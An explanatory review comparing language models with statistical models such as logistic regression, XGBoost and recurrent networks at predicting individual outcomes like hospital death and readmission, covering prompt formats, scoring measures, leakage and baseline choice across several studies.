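# Language models versus statistical models at predicting what happens to individual people

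## What is being compared, and how is a winner decided?

Hospitals, parole boards and lenders often want to know how likely a particular person is to die, be arrested again or miss a loan payment. For decades they have estimated this with statistical models fitted to past cases. In the past few years, researchers have begun making the same predictions with large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and respond to written prompts. They then check which kind of model's predictions were closer to what happened.

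The two kinds of model need a person's record in different forms. *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026), a paper on training them together, gives the record of a man with multiple sclerosis. Most of it fits in one row of a table, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0:

| Age | Sex | Years of disease | Type | Disability score | Earlier relapses | New T2 lesion | New gadolinium lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
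| 34.2 | M | 1.3 | RR | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Written out for a language model, the same facts might look like this:

> The age is 34.2 years. The sex is male. The disease has lasted 1.3 years. The type is relapsing-remitting. The disability score is 1.5. The number of earlier relapses is 2. There is no new T2 lesion from the past year. There is a new gadolinium lesion from the past year.

The disability score runs from 0 to 10, so 1.5 is very mild. The two lesion fields come from brain scans, and a gadolinium lesion is a sign of current inflammation. Suppose the question is whether this man will have another relapse within a year.

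### From a row to a risk

Studies usually compare language models with logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees. Both are tabular baselines, meaning statistical models fitted to rows of coded variables with known outcomes.

Logistic regression multiplies each field by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts that sum, $z$, into a risk between 0 and 1. With an invented constant of −2.0 and invented weights of 0.4 for each earlier relapse and 0.9 for a new gadolinium lesion, the man above has a sum of −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3 and a risk of 0.43. In practice, software searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes of past patients as probable as possible, so if patients with a new lesion relapsed more often, other things being equal, the lesion gets a positive weight. One limitation of simple addition is that a new lesion adds 0.9 whether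 the patient is 20 or 70, unless the analyst includes a term for the combination of lesion and age.

Gradient-boosted trees get around this by building the score from many small decision trees. The software starts every patient at the same score, based on the overall relapse rate, and calculates each patient's error. It then grows a small tree that uses a few yes-or-no splits, such as "more than one earlier relapse" and "younger than 40", to sort patients into groups with similar errors. It adds a fraction of each group's correction to the score and fits the next tree to the error that remains. After perhaps a few hundred rounds, the squeezing formula turns the total into a risk. Because one split can follow another, the model picks up combinations of fields that no analyst specified. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are versions of this method.

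Both methods need past cases, usually hundreds or thousands of patients according to Bigan and Dufour (2026) in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*. The outputs of boosted trees may also need to be adjusted afterwards. *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025), a study of emergency visits and admissions, treats their raw outputs as "pseudo probabilities" and applies a separate correction so that they match observed frequencies.

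### From a text to a risk

Turning a row into text, which researchers call serialization, can be done in many ways. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the idea, tested nine formats on T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters. With no labelled examples, the "The age is 42" template beat a bare list of names and values, but the difference had disappeared by eight training examples. Having another language model, GPT-3, rewrite the row as natural prose worked less well. GPT-3 sometimes made things up, and in a dataset about cars it added that a car was "a good choice", which is close to what T0 was supposed to predict.

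The prompt also has to state which population the person belongs to, because the same facts can go with quite different risks in different populations. A tabular baseline is trained on rows from the population, but a language model that has seen no such rows has only the prompt to identify it. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) turned US census survey answers into prompts. Each prompt had a preamble saying that the respondent was a US resident surveyed in 2018, a list of short sentences about the person, and a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000.

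There are several ways to get a numerical prediction from a language model, and papers that seem to test the same model often use different ones.

One way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to use its token probabilities. The model produces text by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. A researcher can therefore offer two options, A for yes and B for no, and record the probabilities of the two letters without having the model write an answer. Cruz and colleagues define the risk as $P(A)/(P(A)+P(B))$. If A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.45, with the rest spread over other tokens, the risk is 0.40. An option's position also tends to affect its probability, so they ran each question in both orders and averaged the results. Hegselmann and colleagues did much the same with the words "Yes" and "No". The method only works where the provider exposes token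 probabilities.

The alternative is to ask for a probability. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, 2026) gave the ChatGPT web interface, running GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, a file of 435 patients with bleeding in the brain and got back a column of death probabilities to two decimal places. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. That kind of answer has to be converted to a risk before it can be scored, since a "no" that is 80% likely to be correct means a risk of 0.2.

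Token probabilities and stated numbers give different risks. On the census income task, GPT-4o mini (a 2024 model) had a Brier score, a measure of error explained below, of 0.24 from its token probabilities and 0.16 from its stated numbers. Lower is better, and this is a large difference for the same model on the same people. A row labelled "GPT-4o mini" in a results table therefore describes the model combined with one way of asking it for a risk.

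Researchers can also include a few cases with known outcomes in the prompt. Brown and colleagues added up to five labelled patients who resembled the one in question, and filled any gap with random ones. A poor choice of examples can make the predictions worse. Kuo's examples were all patients who had died, and GPT-5.3 Instant gave even more patients a risk above one half with these examples than without them. Kuo acknowledges that using only patients who had died may be part of the reason.

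"Few-shot" is the usual name for this, but it is also used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on labelled cases from the task. In Hegselmann and colleagues' paper, few-shot means that training on a handful of labelled rows changed the model's weights. "Zero-shot" should mean no labelled examples, but it is used loosely too. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 31 models on hospital data, describes a GPT-4o result as zero-shot although the prompt used in-context learning, the common term for learning from material in the prompt. The distinction matters because a fine-tuned language model has learned from local outcomes, just as XGBoost has. If it wins, that is little evidence of what a language model can do for a hospital that has no outcome data.

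The last method uses the language model's embedding of a text, a long list of numbers that represents it, instead of the model's answer. Researchers can compute one embedding per patient, without changing the language model's weights, and train a small classifier such as logistic regression on the embeddings and the known outcomes. The classifier then makes the predictions. Zhu and colleagues tried prompting, embeddings and fine-tuning on clinical notes. Fine-tuning generally worked better than the other two for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B, while the most advanced models did best with a plain zero-shot prompt.

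Psychologists have long debated a similar comparison, between actuarial formulas and the judgment of clinicians. *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) recounts seventy years of research finding that the formulas predict better. The best-known argument for judgment is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case. A formula gives a man a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows this can predict better than the formula, which has no variable for broken legs. A language model applies one procedure to every case, as a formula does, but like a clinician it can also read free text that might mention the broken leg and use general knowledge about how the injury would affect the man's plans.

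### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model has scored five patients, two of whom died. The right half of the table shows the effect of halving every score.

| Outcome | Score | Squared error | Halved score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| Died | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Survived | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Survived | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
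| Survived | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | 0.15 | | 0.2075 |

The most common measure is AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a random person who had the outcome gets a higher score than a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives two patients who died scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient who died has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all the scores would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

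The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better. Halving the predicted probabilities raises the score from 0.15 to about 0.21. Predicting 0.4 for every patient, the true share of deaths, would score 0.24. The halved probabilities still rank the patients as well as before, but they have lost most of their advantage over that constant prediction because they are no longer calibrated, meaning that they no longer agree with the observed frequency of deaths.

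This can change who wins. On the census income task, Cruz and colleagues found the same AUROC of 0.86 for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, two open models current at the time of their 2024 study. Logistic regression, trained on 1.5 million people, managed only 0.79. On the Brier score, however, Mixtral tied with logistic regression at 0.18 and Llama lost badly at 0.27. A paper that reported AUROC alone would have two language-model wins over the linear baseline, and a paper that reported the Brier score alone would have none. (XGBoost beat all of them on both measures, with 0.90 and 0.13.)

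The Brier score can also mislead when an outcome is rare. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.05 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. A similar effect probably explains an odd result in a study by Brown and colleagues, which tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted which emergency patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. The study used MIMIC-IV, part of a public family of de-identified hospital datasets from Boston. GPT-4 ranked patients better than GPT-3.5 did (AUROC 0.602 against 0.517) but had a far worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.06). GPT-3.5's ranking was close to useless despite its low Brier score.

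Rare outcomes cause trouble for AUROC too, so some papers add AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged. The curve shows how precision changes as the cut-off for flagging drops and recall rises. In the example above, the top-ranked patient died, so flagging only that patient gives a precision of 1. Catching the second death requires flagging three patients, two of whom died, so precision falls to 2/3. Averaging the two precisions, a standard way to compute AUPRC, gives 0.83.

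Now suppose there are ten survivors at each of the three survivor scores. AUROC is still 5/6. But to catch the second death, we now have to flag twelve patients, only two of whom die, so precision is 1/6 and AUPRC falls to 0.58. The extra false alarms matter to a nurse who has to visit every flagged patient, but they don't change AUROC. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of people with the outcome, so AUPRC, unlike AUROC, cannot be compared across tasks with different outcome rates.

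*REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 language models with tabular baselines on seven clinical tasks, using three measures. A language model won in only one of the 21 pairings of task and measure. On a task about early intensive care, Gemini-2-Flash reached an AUPRC of 0.8540, while the best baseline, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), reached 0.8473. The win depended on the choice of measure, since no language model won that task on the other two. It is also weak evidence that language models predict better, because the lead was less than 0.01 and was the best result from 15 models.

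Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, depends heavily on the cut-off. In Kuo's study, at a cut-off of 0.5, zero-shot GPT-5.3 Instant was correct for about 64% of patients and XGBoost for about 88%. About 80% of the patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been more accurate than the language model. Its accuracy was low because its estimated probabilities of death ran high. With each model at the cut-off that best balanced its two kinds of error, 0.86 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.16 for XGBoost, accuracy was 76% and 83%. Their AUROCs, which need no cut-off, were 0.874 and 0.913. XGBoost did better in all three comparisons, but its lead at 0.5 was mostly an effect of the cut-off.

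A difference also has to be larger than chance would produce, and whether a study can show this depends on how many people had the outcome. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) predicted which emergency patients would come back after discharge and need admission within nine days. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini had an AUROC of 0.789 and CatBoost 0.720. But only 106 of the 10,000 visits in the sample led to such a return, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.095 to 0.196, so the gap could be due to chance. The apparent win also depended on the choice of baseline, since plain logistic regression reached 0.799 at the same hospital.

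### Four comparisons that look alike

Two studies can use the same measures and still answer different questions. One may give the language model and the baseline the same inputs, while another gives the language model more. The baseline may also come from the same hospital or court system as the test cases, or from another population.

| Inputs | Baseline | What a language-model win could reflect |
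|---|---|---|
| Same | Trained locally | Better use of the same facts |
| Different | Trained locally | Better use of the facts, or extra facts in the text |
| Same | Imported | Better use of the facts, or a baseline that fits another population |
| Different | Imported | Any of these |

A zero-shot language model faces a severe test when it receives the same inputs as a statistical model trained on local patients. In Kuo's study, both models received the same 18 fields, and XGBoost had learned from 1,016 patients at the same three hospitals. But inputs drawn from the same records can still differ in content or in how easily each model can interpret them. When Hegselmann and colleagues moved from small public tables to insurance claims, the language model T0 could take only about 400 words, so they cut each patient's history down to selected conditions, while logistic regression kept an indicator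 for every medical concept over three time windows. Brown and colleagues filled in missing numbers with −1. Boosted trees can learn from the training data that −1 behaves unlike any real value, but a language model with no training rows has to infer from the prompt that a blood pressure of −1 means nobody measured it.

Liu and colleagues gave their language models doctors' notes as well as coded fields, while the main baselines had only the coded fields. The language model came out ahead at one hospital, and at the other there was no significant difference from the best baseline. Laqueur and Copus likewise compared language models that read parole hearing transcripts with a model built on 91 administrative variables. The source of an advantage may not matter to somebody choosing a system to install, but a researcher who wants to know whether the language model predicts better or just had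 more information has to give the baseline the text in some form, or take the text away from the language model. Zhu and colleagues did something close to the first of these. They compared language models on clinical notes with BERT models, an older and smaller kind of text model, fine-tuned on the same notes, and reported the models for coded fields separately.

A baseline imported from elsewhere is easier to beat. Liu and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clinical prediction models get worse when they move between institutions, and even between sites of one network. A risk score fitted to patients in one country and applied in another may lose to a language model for that reason alone. This can still be the right comparison for some users. Brown and colleagues note that community hospitals may lack the data, computing power and staff to train their own model. Such a hospital has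 to choose between somebody else's formula and a language model, so a comparison with an XGBoost model trained on 1,000 local patients would not help it. Some studies change the inputs as well as importing the baseline, for example by comparing a language model given the full case file with a questionnaire score from another state. These studies can still show the hospital which one did better, but they can't explain the difference.

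The inputs also have to date from before the prediction is made. Zhu and colleagues tested predictions of death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours after admission, and also from discharge summaries, which doctors write once the outcome is known. The summaries therefore contain information that would not exist when somebody needs the prediction, a problem called leakage. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes, but they concede that leakage remains and call the task with discharge summaries document classification. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 on that task, while the best language model reached 0.908 on the admission notes.

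## Given the same structured medical record, which predicts better?

When both kinds of model receive the same coded hospital data, the tabular model trained on local patients nearly always predicts better. Its lead in AUROC ranges from about 0.04 for some predictions of death to 0.2 or more for readmission. One apparent exception is a recent benchmark in which GPT-4o beat a fully trained XGBoost by a wide margin. However, simple neural networks trained on the same patients beat GPT-4o, which suggests a problem with the XGBoost baseline.

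### GPT-4 at two hospitals

Brown and colleagues published their comparison in March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. They used 28,880 Vanderbilt records to predict whether a hospital patient would go home within 24 hours, and 393,576 MIMIC-IV records to predict whether an emergency patient would go to intensive care within 24 hours. The intensive care predictions used age, race, means of arrival, vital signs at triage and counts of earlier hospital stays. The baseline was CatBoost at its default settings, and the language models made predictions for 1,500 randomly chosen patients from each dataset.

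| Model | AUROC, going home (Vanderbilt) | AUROC, intensive care (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4 with five labelled patients in the prompt | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.894 |

The Vanderbilt task was hard for a language model. The inputs were five fields such as age and insurance type, plus 15 features from the audit log, which tracks how staff use the electronic record. Brown and colleagues chose those 15 because they had been the most useful to CatBoost in a preliminary run. A language model's training data probably contains very little about how audit-log activity relates to going home. But this can't fully explain why GPT-4 lost, because it lost by even more on MIMIC-IV, where the inputs were ordinary triage facts that any nurse could interpret.

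Hospitals may want to remove demographic details or make them less specific before sending records to an outside company, so Brown and colleagues tested how this affects predictions. They replaced exact values with broad categories, then with two-way splits such as white or not white, and finally removed the demographic fields. CatBoost's AUROC never changed by more than 0.003. GPT-4's changed more, and not always in the same direction. At Vanderbilt it rose slightly, from 0.629 with all the demographic fields to 0.649 with none. On MIMIC-IV, with labelled patients in the prompt, it fell from 0.610 to 0.530. Brown and colleagues conclude that language models are much more sensitive to demographic detail.

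The published intervals make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is. The 95% interval for GPT-4 at Vanderbilt runs from 0.625 to 0.634, which is implausibly narrow for 1,500 patients. It appears to describe the average of 30 resamples of the predictions, which varies much less than a single result. Multiplying the half-width by √30 gives roughly ±0.025, about the size of most of the changes in GPT-4's score at Vanderbilt. CatBoost's lead of more than 0.2 is far too large for the wider interval to change which model is ahead.

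Brown and colleagues also compared the models' fairness across groups defined by race, sex and age, using two measures. The first averages the gap between groups in the share of true cases flagged and the gap in the share of false alarms. The second is the gap in the share of all patients flagged. Across the two datasets, zero-shot GPT-4 was significantly fairer than CatBoost in all 12 comparisons. With labelled patients in the prompt, it was fairer in 10.

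GPT-4's fairness is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flagged patients at random would get a perfect score on both measures. It would flag every group at the same rate, with the same share of true cases and false alarms. GPT-4's predictions were not that far from random. A model also scores worse on the second measure if it flags older patients more often, even if older patients do need intensive care more often. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's fairness seems to come with worse predictions for everyone, and that it would be hard to justify using GPT-4 on those grounds. Zhu and colleagues likewise found the leading zero-shot language models generally fairer than many conventional models, though those language models predicted better than GPT-4 did here.

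### Do size, prompting or fine-tuning close the gap?

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models, different prompts or fine-tuning would help. The paper appeared at a conference in August 2026, but a first version circulated in 2024 and its language models, such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, date from around then. It is best read as a record of how models of that period performed. All 22 language models are open, because Chen and colleagues read the MIMIC licence as forbidding closed ones such as GPT-4.

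The models predicted length of stay, death in hospital and readmission for adults on their first visit. The inputs were age, sex, and the visit's diagnoses, procedures and drugs, with the codes translated into words for the language models. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes for billing after a stay ends, so predicting death from them is easier than predicting it from what doctors know on the first day. This helps both kinds of model, so the scores overstate how well either can forecast.

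For predicting death on MIMIC-III, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.960 and logistic regression reached 0.946. The best of 15 language models with up to about 9 billion parameters was Internist-7B, a medical model, at 0.873. Medical training did not help reliably. Med42-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on medical text, scored 0.826, while Llama 3 8B itself scored 0.854.

Chen and colleagues measure the effect of model size with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single cut-off. Larger models were often better at predicting death. On MIMIC-III, Meditron-70B, another medical model, had an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for its 7-billion-parameter version and 0.64 for XGBoost. They describe the remaining gap as large, and on MIMIC-III it was, but on MIMIC-IV Meditron-70B nearly tied with XGBoost (0.479 against 0.482). The result didn't carry over to other outcomes.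 For readmission on MIMIC-III, Meditron-70B had an F1 of 0.09, less than the 0.14 that flagging every patient would have given.

Prompting made less difference. The clearest gain was in predicting length of stay, where adding labelled examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.26 to 0.52 on a sample of MIMIC-III patients, still below XGBoost's 0.64. Asking the models to reason step by step often made their predictions worse. Llama 3 70B's F1 for death fell from 0.30 to zero, meaning it correctly flagged none of the patients who died.

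Fine-tuning is the more interesting test because it removes the baselines' most obvious advantage, which is having been trained on patient data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on the same training patients as the tabular baselines, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning clearly improved predictions of length of stay, improved predictions of death by less, and did not improve predictions of readmission. Most of the fine-tuned models still did worse than XGBoost. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B beat three of the conventional models at predicting death on MIMIC-IV, but the same method brought no similar improvement on MIMIC-III.

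So fine-tuning a language model on the local cases was not enough, at least for small models and this kind of fine-tuning. The training set was fairly small, partly because Chen and colleagues balanced the two classes by discarding many patients who didn't have the outcome. A boosted tree model can learn quite a lot from a few thousand rows. Fine-tuning adapts a model with billions of weights to the same rows, written as text, and may need more of them to do as well.

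### Fifteen stronger models, seven outcomes

*REACT-LLM*, from November 2025, included the closed models that Chen and colleagues had left out and used a richer record. Each intensive care patient had 65 diagnosis fields, 27 procedures, 55 drugs given in the first 24 hours, and 115 vital signs and laboratory results, each summarized as its median over those 24 hours. The baselines trained on 6,600 patients at default settings, so tuning them would probably improve their results a little. Here are the best baseline and the best language model on MIMIC-III for five of the seven outcomes. SVM is a support vector machine, another tabular baseline.

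| Outcome | Best baseline | AUROC | Best language model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | XGBoost | 0.909 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.870 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | Logistic regression | 0.855 | Gemini-2-Pro | 0.712 |
| Sepsis | Random forest | 0.823 | Qwen3-235B | 0.689 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | SVM | 0.734 | Gemini-2-Flash | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Logistic regression | 0.733 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.523 |

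The statistical models' lead is small for death and large for everything else. The only language-model win was Gemini-2-Flash's narrow lead on AUPRC in the table's fourth task. That task is strange to call a prediction, since the inputs cover 24 hours of data and the outcome is settled within 12. Nearly 70% of the patients had the outcome, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.70.

The language models in this table received each record as a prose narrative, which was not the best format for all of them. In a separate test, Qwen3-235B did best with JSON, a format of labelled fields, and o3-mini did best with plain comma-separated rows. Choosing the right format for a model raised its score by up to about 0.06. That is more than the gap for predicting death, but the four models in the format test did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language model that came closest on that outcome.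 For a long stay, sepsis or readmission, a gain of 0.06 would still leave most of the gap.

The readmission results are unusual. Most of the 15 language models had an AUROC below 0.5, as did all 15 of the smaller models in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. The models below 0.5 tended to rank patients who were readmitted as lower risk than patients who were not.

A likely reason is that patients who die in hospital cannot be readmitted. In the MIMIC-III sample for REACT-LLM, 27.0% of patients died in hospital and 13.6% came back within 30 days. If the deaths stayed in the data as "not readmitted", as the definition of the outcome implies, then a language model that gives the sickest patients the highest risk will put many of the dead at the top of its list. Take an extreme case, in which the model ranks everyone who died above everyone who survived, and ranks the survivors at random. The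 patients who were not readmitted make up 86.4% of the sample, and 59.4% of the sample are survivors who were not readmitted. A readmitted patient outranks one of those survivors half the time and never outranks a patient who died, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{59.4}{86.4}\times 0.5 \approx 0.34.$$

The real models did better, mostly scoring between 0.43 and 0.50, as one would expect if they partly followed this pattern. A tabular baseline does not make this error, because its training data contain thousands of very sick patients who never came back.

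Zhu and colleagues' benchmark offers some support for this explanation. They counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission and told the models so in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, reached an AUROC of 0.739 on their benchmark, compared with 0.429 in REACT-LLM. The two benchmarks used different inputs and prompts, so the definition may not explain all of the difference. But part of the baselines' large lead on readmission probably comes from learning a quirk of the label, which a sentence in the prompt could have explained to the language models. Logistic regression's 0.733 may also come partly from recognizing patients who were about to die.

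### When XGBoost is the weak model

ClinicRealm, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, is more favourable to language models than the other studies on coded data. It also shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

For MIMIC-IV, Zhu and colleagues kept each day's last value for 17 physiological measurements. They kept the final seven days of a stay separate and merged anything earlier into one initial step, so each patient's record is a time series of up to eight steps. The conventional models were trained on 8,750 patients, with another 1,250 for validation, and every model was tested on the same 200 patients, of whom 17 died. The series runs to the end of the stay, and Zhu and colleagues call the death task retrospective. A model that does well on it can recognize from the measurements that a patient has died or is about to, which is easier than forecasting the death on the first day.

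Zhu and colleagues ran the language models in April 2025 and added GPT-5 for the 2026 version of their paper. Most of the figures below come from the 2025 version.

| Model | AUROC, death | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.642 |
| Random forest | 0.671 | 0.574 |
| CatBoost | 0.712 | 0.618 |
| GPT-5 | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.840 | 0.739 |
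| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.627 |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| LSTM | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| AdaCare | 0.943 | 0.823 |

The last three are neural networks that process the days in order and carry a summary forward from each day to the next. An LSTM is a recurrent network built to retain information for longer, and AdaCare is designed specifically for hospital records. The GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 figures come from a prompt that included units, reference ranges and a worked example of another patient. Without the example, GPT-4o scored only 0.762 for death.

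GPT-4o, with no training on local patients, beats XGBoost trained on 8,750 of them by more than 0.2, but it loses to the plain recurrent network by about 0.06. Both results are in the same table, so whether the language model appears to win depends on which trained model it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues do not claim a win over fully trained models, and they call specialized conventional models the gold standard for structured records when there is enough data.

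The trees' results are suspiciously low. Boosted trees did much better on similar tasks in the other studies:

| Study | Outcome | Inputs | Boosted trees, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Death, MIMIC-III | Codes for the whole visit | 0.960 |
| REACT-LLM | Death, MIMIC-III | Codes, plus first-day drugs and measurements | 0.909 |
| Brown and colleagues | Intensive care, MIMIC-IV | Triage facts and earlier stays | 0.894 |
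| Zhu and colleagues | Death, MIMIC-IV | 17 measurements, to the end of the stay | 0.646 |

XGBoost had only 17 measurements for predicting death, far fewer than the other trees had. But the recurrent network reached 0.918 from the same 17, so they contained enough information for a better prediction. GPT-4o also predicted better from them than XGBoost did, without being given any training patients. XGBoost is unlikely to need more than 8,750 patients to learn that a collapsing blood pressure on the last day means a higher risk of death.

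One plausible explanation is how the trees received the time series. A tree model needs one row per patient with the same columns for everyone, so up to eight days of measurements have to fit into a single row. The appendix on data preparation describes the daily series and how Zhu and colleagues filled its gaps by carrying the last value forward, but not how they converted the series into one row.

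The choice of columns can make a large difference. If each day of the stay has its own set of columns, counted from the first day, one patient's last blood pressure may be in the column for day 3 and another's in the column for day 7. No single column then holds the most recent blood pressure, which is probably the most useful fact in the record, and a tree model would have to learn where to find it separately for each length of stay. Averaging each measurement over the whole stay would obscure a sharp decline at the end. An analyst who wanted a good tree model would instead create columns for each measurement's latest, lowest and highest values and its recent change.

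*CPLLM* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024), an earlier paper on fine-tuning language models for clinical prediction, describes models such as logistic regression and random forests as relying only on whether an event is present or absent, without modelling the order of events. Researchers often do set these models up this way, but the limitation comes from their choice of input columns. Adding a few columns can capture much of the information in the order of events.

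Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on records of Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, with 73 laboratory tests and vital signs, and the results are some evidence that their handling of the trees was not simply broken. CatBoost, trained on only 140 patients, scored 0.992 for predicting death. XGBoost scored 0.981, GPT-4o's best score was 0.968, and the plain recurrent network scored 0.964. Whatever conversion they used for the trees worked well enough on this dataset. But deaths were very common (91 of the 200 test patients) and the task was easy, so even a poor conversion might have kept enough information.

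The small test set is another reason for caution, though it doesn't explain XGBoost's poor result. With only 17 deaths, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's AUROC is about 0.04, so its apparent lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance. AdaCare's lead over GPT-4o is clearer on AUPRC, where AdaCare scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 0.42.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat the recurrent networks as the fair baseline for this dataset and set aside the trees' results until someone reruns the trees with better columns. If we do, ClinicRealm agrees with the other studies. Zhu and colleagues also trained the conventional models on just 10 patients. That comparison, discussed in the next section, has the same weakness where it relies on the trees.

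### What local training provides

The baselines are usually thought to predict better because they learn local numeric thresholds, combinations of fields, outcome rates and measurement habits. All of these are real advantages, but the studies suggest that some matter more than others.

Combinations of fields and thresholds seem to explain little of the statistical models' lead over language models. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted fields, uses neither, yet in REACT-LLM it practically tied with XGBoost at predicting death (0.908 against 0.909) and beat it at predicting readmission (0.733 against 0.686). In Chen and colleagues' study, it was only slightly behind XGBoost at predicting death. If combinations and thresholds were the main source of the lead, logistic regression should have lost most of it.

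Logistic regression has a weight for every field, estimated from thousands of local patients. The REACT-LLM record has more than 260 fields. A doctor or a language model can judge whether a given field raises or lowers the risk in most cases, and that a very high lactate is worse than a slightly low sodium. Judging how much worse is much harder, as is adding up 260 such judgments consistently for patient after patient. This difficulty was part of the case for formulas over clinicians long before language models existed.

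Textbook knowledge is also less useful in intensive care than one might expect. Reference ranges describe healthy people, and nearly everyone in intensive care is outside some of them. Adding units, reference ranges and a worked example raised DeepSeek-R1's AUROC for death from 0.737 to 0.840 in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but the same changes lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, from 0.707 to 0.616. Five clinicians also rated the written reasoning of the best model on structured records. For death, they gave it 4.1 out of 5 for reasoning and completeness but only 3.4 for clinical accuracy and safety, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to details that the model misread or made up from the dense numbers. (A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its risk, so this is indirect evidence.)

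A hospital's measurement habits are harder for a language model to infer. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so a missing test can be reassuring. How reassuring depends on the hospital, since one may test everybody and another only the sickest patients. A tabular baseline can learn this from past rows if the analyst keeps missing values marked as missing. The audit-log features at Vanderbilt are an extreme case because they record only staff behaviour. CatBoost predicted discharge well from these features and a few demographic fields, but GPT-4 did not.

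Zhu and colleagues gave the language models more information about missing data than the conventional models. They marked missing values as missing for the language models, but filled them in with the previous value for the conventional models, which hid the fact that nobody had taken a new measurement. The recurrent networks, which were among the conventional models, still predicted better than the language models.

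A model can overestimate every patient's risk and still rank the patients correctly, so not knowing local outcome rates does not explain a low AUROC. It does cause errors when the size of the prediction matters. Zhu and colleagues asked the models how many more days each Wuhan patient would stay in hospital. XGBoost was off by 3.1 days on average and the plain recurrent network by 2.1. GPT-4o was off by 14.6 days with the basic prompt and by 17.9 with the more elaborate one. The average stay in the test set was about 7 days, so predicting that everyone would go home immediately would have given an error of roughly 7. GPT-4o must have predicted stays of several weeks, and nothing in the prompt corrected this. XGBoost was off by only 4.2 days even when it was trained on just 10 labelled patients.

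### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Language models have probably narrowed the gap with statistical models at predicting death in hospital. Brown and colleagues found GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3.5 on both of their tasks, and concluded that the models were improving across releases. On the REACT-LLM death task, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 0.822 and o3-mini (January 2025) scored 0.859, against XGBoost's 0.909. In Kuo's study of patients with bleeding in the brain, GPT-5.3 Instant came within 0.04 of XGBoost in March 2026, given the same 18 fields. These gaps are much smaller than the 0.2 to 0.3 by which GPT-4 lost in Brown and colleagues' study, although the outcomes in that study were different and may have been harder for a language model to predict.

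Newer models have not always predicted better. Claude 4 scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the REACT-LLM death prediction task (0.825 against 0.870). GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 0.813 for predicting death in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, above GPT-4o without a worked example but below GPT-4o with one. That benchmark's test set had only 17 deaths, so neither difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is strong evidence.

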